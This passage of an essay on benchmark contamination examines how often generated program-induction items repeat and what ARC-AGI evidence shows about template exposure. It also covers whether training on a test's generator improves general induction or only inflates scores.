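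A new programming language prevents a model from reusing memorised code word for word, but the model can still translate a function it knows into that language. If the generator produces the same kinds of rules as before, the model can also use what it has learned about how likely each kind is.

### How often fresh rules repeat

Fresh items help only if they are really new. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) proposes measuring a test's "collision rate", the average overlap between two independently generated versions.

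Suppose a generator draws each rule uniformly from 2^40 possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and a model has already seen a billion different ones. The chance that a fresh rule is one of them is

10^9 / 2^40 ≈ 0.09%

so a test of 1,000 items would contain about one repeat. This is too few to matter.

The answer changes completely if the generator favours short rules. If a rule comes up with probability p, the chance that it appeared at least once in N earlier draws is

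1 − (1 − p)^N

Under Solomonoff's weights, a particular rule of l bits has probability p = 2^(−l), so the 8-bit doubling program comes up about four million times in a billion draws.

| Length of the rule | Chance that a billion draws included it |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | almost 100% |
| 30 bits | 61% |
| 35 bits | 2.9% |
| 40 bits | 0.09% |

The share of repeats depends on how often the generator produces short rules. The earlier generator picks every length from 1 to 100 bits equally often, so about 24% of fresh items would repeat one of the first billion items. Almost every program of up to 20 bits would already have appeared, but hardly any program longer than 30 bits would have.

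Simplicity weighting therefore makes it harder to produce fresh items, because a generator soon runs out of short rules. These figures probably understate the problem, because different programs can compute the same function.

An examiner could nearly eliminate repeats by leaving out every rule shorter than 41 bits. But the test would lose most of its easy items, and a solver who answered "1, 2, 4" with the 8-bit doubling rule would be relying on a rule that the generator never used.

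Existing generators show the same problem. SLR-Bench, the test about trains going east or west, comes from a generator described in *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025). Most levels have 1,000 training tasks, but the three simplest have only 26, 234 and 793, presumably because the generator ran out of different ones. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) say that no two items from their library of more than 100 task generators are identical, but this can't be true of every generator. One task is to spell a word backwards, and in one experiment the words can be as short as three letters. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, so any longer list of them has to repeat some.

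In PBEBench, whole items should almost never repeat, because the words are random, but the hidden functions can repeat. About one in nine of the rules the generator draws for PBEBench-Lite replaces a single letter with another, and there are only 17 letters. Among a billion random two-rule cascades, any particular pair of such rules would appear about 150 times. The generator's duplicate check would not remove these repeats, because the words differ.

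### Green is 3, magenta is 6

The best-known evidence that a program induction test has entered training comes from ARC-AGI. During verification by the ARC Prize Foundation, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6)". The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6.

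The colour code is arbitrary, so the model could hardly have worked it out from the grids. This is strong evidence that the model had been exposed to the template, but it doesn't show that it had seen any private task. Chollet and colleagues think the exposure helps models solve the puzzles, although they can't measure how much or tell whether it was deliberate.

Some exposure is part of the design, because the foundation publishes training tasks to teach solvers the format and basic concepts. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could go much further by having a model invent and solve similar puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a private task may closely resemble something in the training data even though nobody leaked it. The foundation therefore wants future private sets to differ in kind from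 anything public.

A system can make some progress on ARC-AGI without any such training. CompressARC, an entry described by Chollet and colleagues, starts with a small random network for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone to find a short description of the grids. It solved at least 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Because each network starts out random, earlier exposure to puzzles could not have contaminated it, although its designers knew what ARC puzzles look like.

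### What training on a generator teaches

A model trained on a generator's items may learn only that generator's patterns, or it may get better at induction in general. In the KoLMogorov Test, a model trained on synthetic sequences almost never succeeded on real data. Other experiments have had better results.

Helff and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on their puzzles about trains, with no overlap between the training rules and the test rules.

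| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New train rules (levels completed, out of 20) | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Rules about houses | 10.3% | 42.3% |
| High-school statistics questions from the MMLU exam | 42.6% | 59.7% |
| CLUTRR, working out family relationships from stories | 25.5% | 32.1% |
| LogiQA, logic questions written by people | 30.1% | 31.0% |

Training still helped on the house puzzles, which use different words and relationships. But these puzzles come from the same software, and part of the improvement was in writing valid code. Before training, 20% of the model's rules about trains were not valid Prolog, the language the test uses. After training, all of them were valid. The gains on outside tests can't come from this, but they range from less than one percentage point to 17.

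Stojanovski and colleagues trained small models on some types of generated task and tested them on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised one model's score from 23.8% to 52.9% in algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% in geometry. But training on algebra or games lowered the score on ARC-type puzzles from 6.5% to just over 4%. Gains also varied by model. Training on generated mathematics tasks raised Qwen2.5-3B from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but raised a Llama model of similar size by only 1.1 percentage points.

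Training on games can also improve a model's performance on other tasks. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text-based games. The model got better at new rounds of the same games and solved 63.48% of a set of Reasoning Gym problems it had not trained on. It did worse on those problems without extra training, and when trained on mathematics or code instead.

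So training on a generator's problems can teach a model more than the patterns specific to that generator. All of these models are small, though, and a frontier model already trained on a lot of mathematics and code may gain less.

### Is it cheating to learn the generator?

Learning which rules a generator is likely to produce can be defended as a legitimate skill, because induction is impossible without some expectation about which rules are likely. People get their expectations from experience, and a model that infers the generator's odds from examples of its output is also doing induction. Legg and Hutter wanted to allow such practice, and it is fair when the examiner publishes the odds.

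The opposing view follows from Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system that has practised on millions of similar puzzles may have little left to learn during the test, so its score partly measures how much its developer prepared it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also warns that one model can outscore another because it has had more exposure to the task, without being better at it.

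Which view is right depends on what the examiner wants to conclude. Practice is fair if the claim is that a system can infer rules from a particular generator, just as a chess player may study openings. But a high score after heavy practice is weak evidence that the system can infer unfamiliar rules in general. For example, Helff and colleagues' model more than doubled its score on trains but hardly improved on LogiQA.

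Scores on generated items can still give some information about performance on other tasks. Naik and colleagues tested eleven open models on 21 problems with real sound changes, and the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with their ranking on PBEBench-Lite. But as far as anyone knows, none of these models had trained on problems from the generator, and the correlation might weaken if some had.

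One remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* notes that the results can depend heavily on the practice material. A generator would make choosing that material easier, because it can supply any number of items like those in the test. But the examiner needs permission to train the models, and developers of commercial models may not give it.

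Another approach is to keep whole generators out of training. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes training on 13 types of task from Reasoning Gym and reporting separate scores for those types, for ten others that the model never trained on, and for outside tests. A large gap between the first two scores would suggest that the model had mostly learned patterns specific to the generators it trained on.

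When a generator is secret and the examples are ambiguous, solvers have to guess how likely it is to produce each function. But if the examiner publishes those odds, developers will know exactly what to train on. An examiner can avoid this conflict by giving enough examples to rule out the likely rival functions, so that the odds matter much less.
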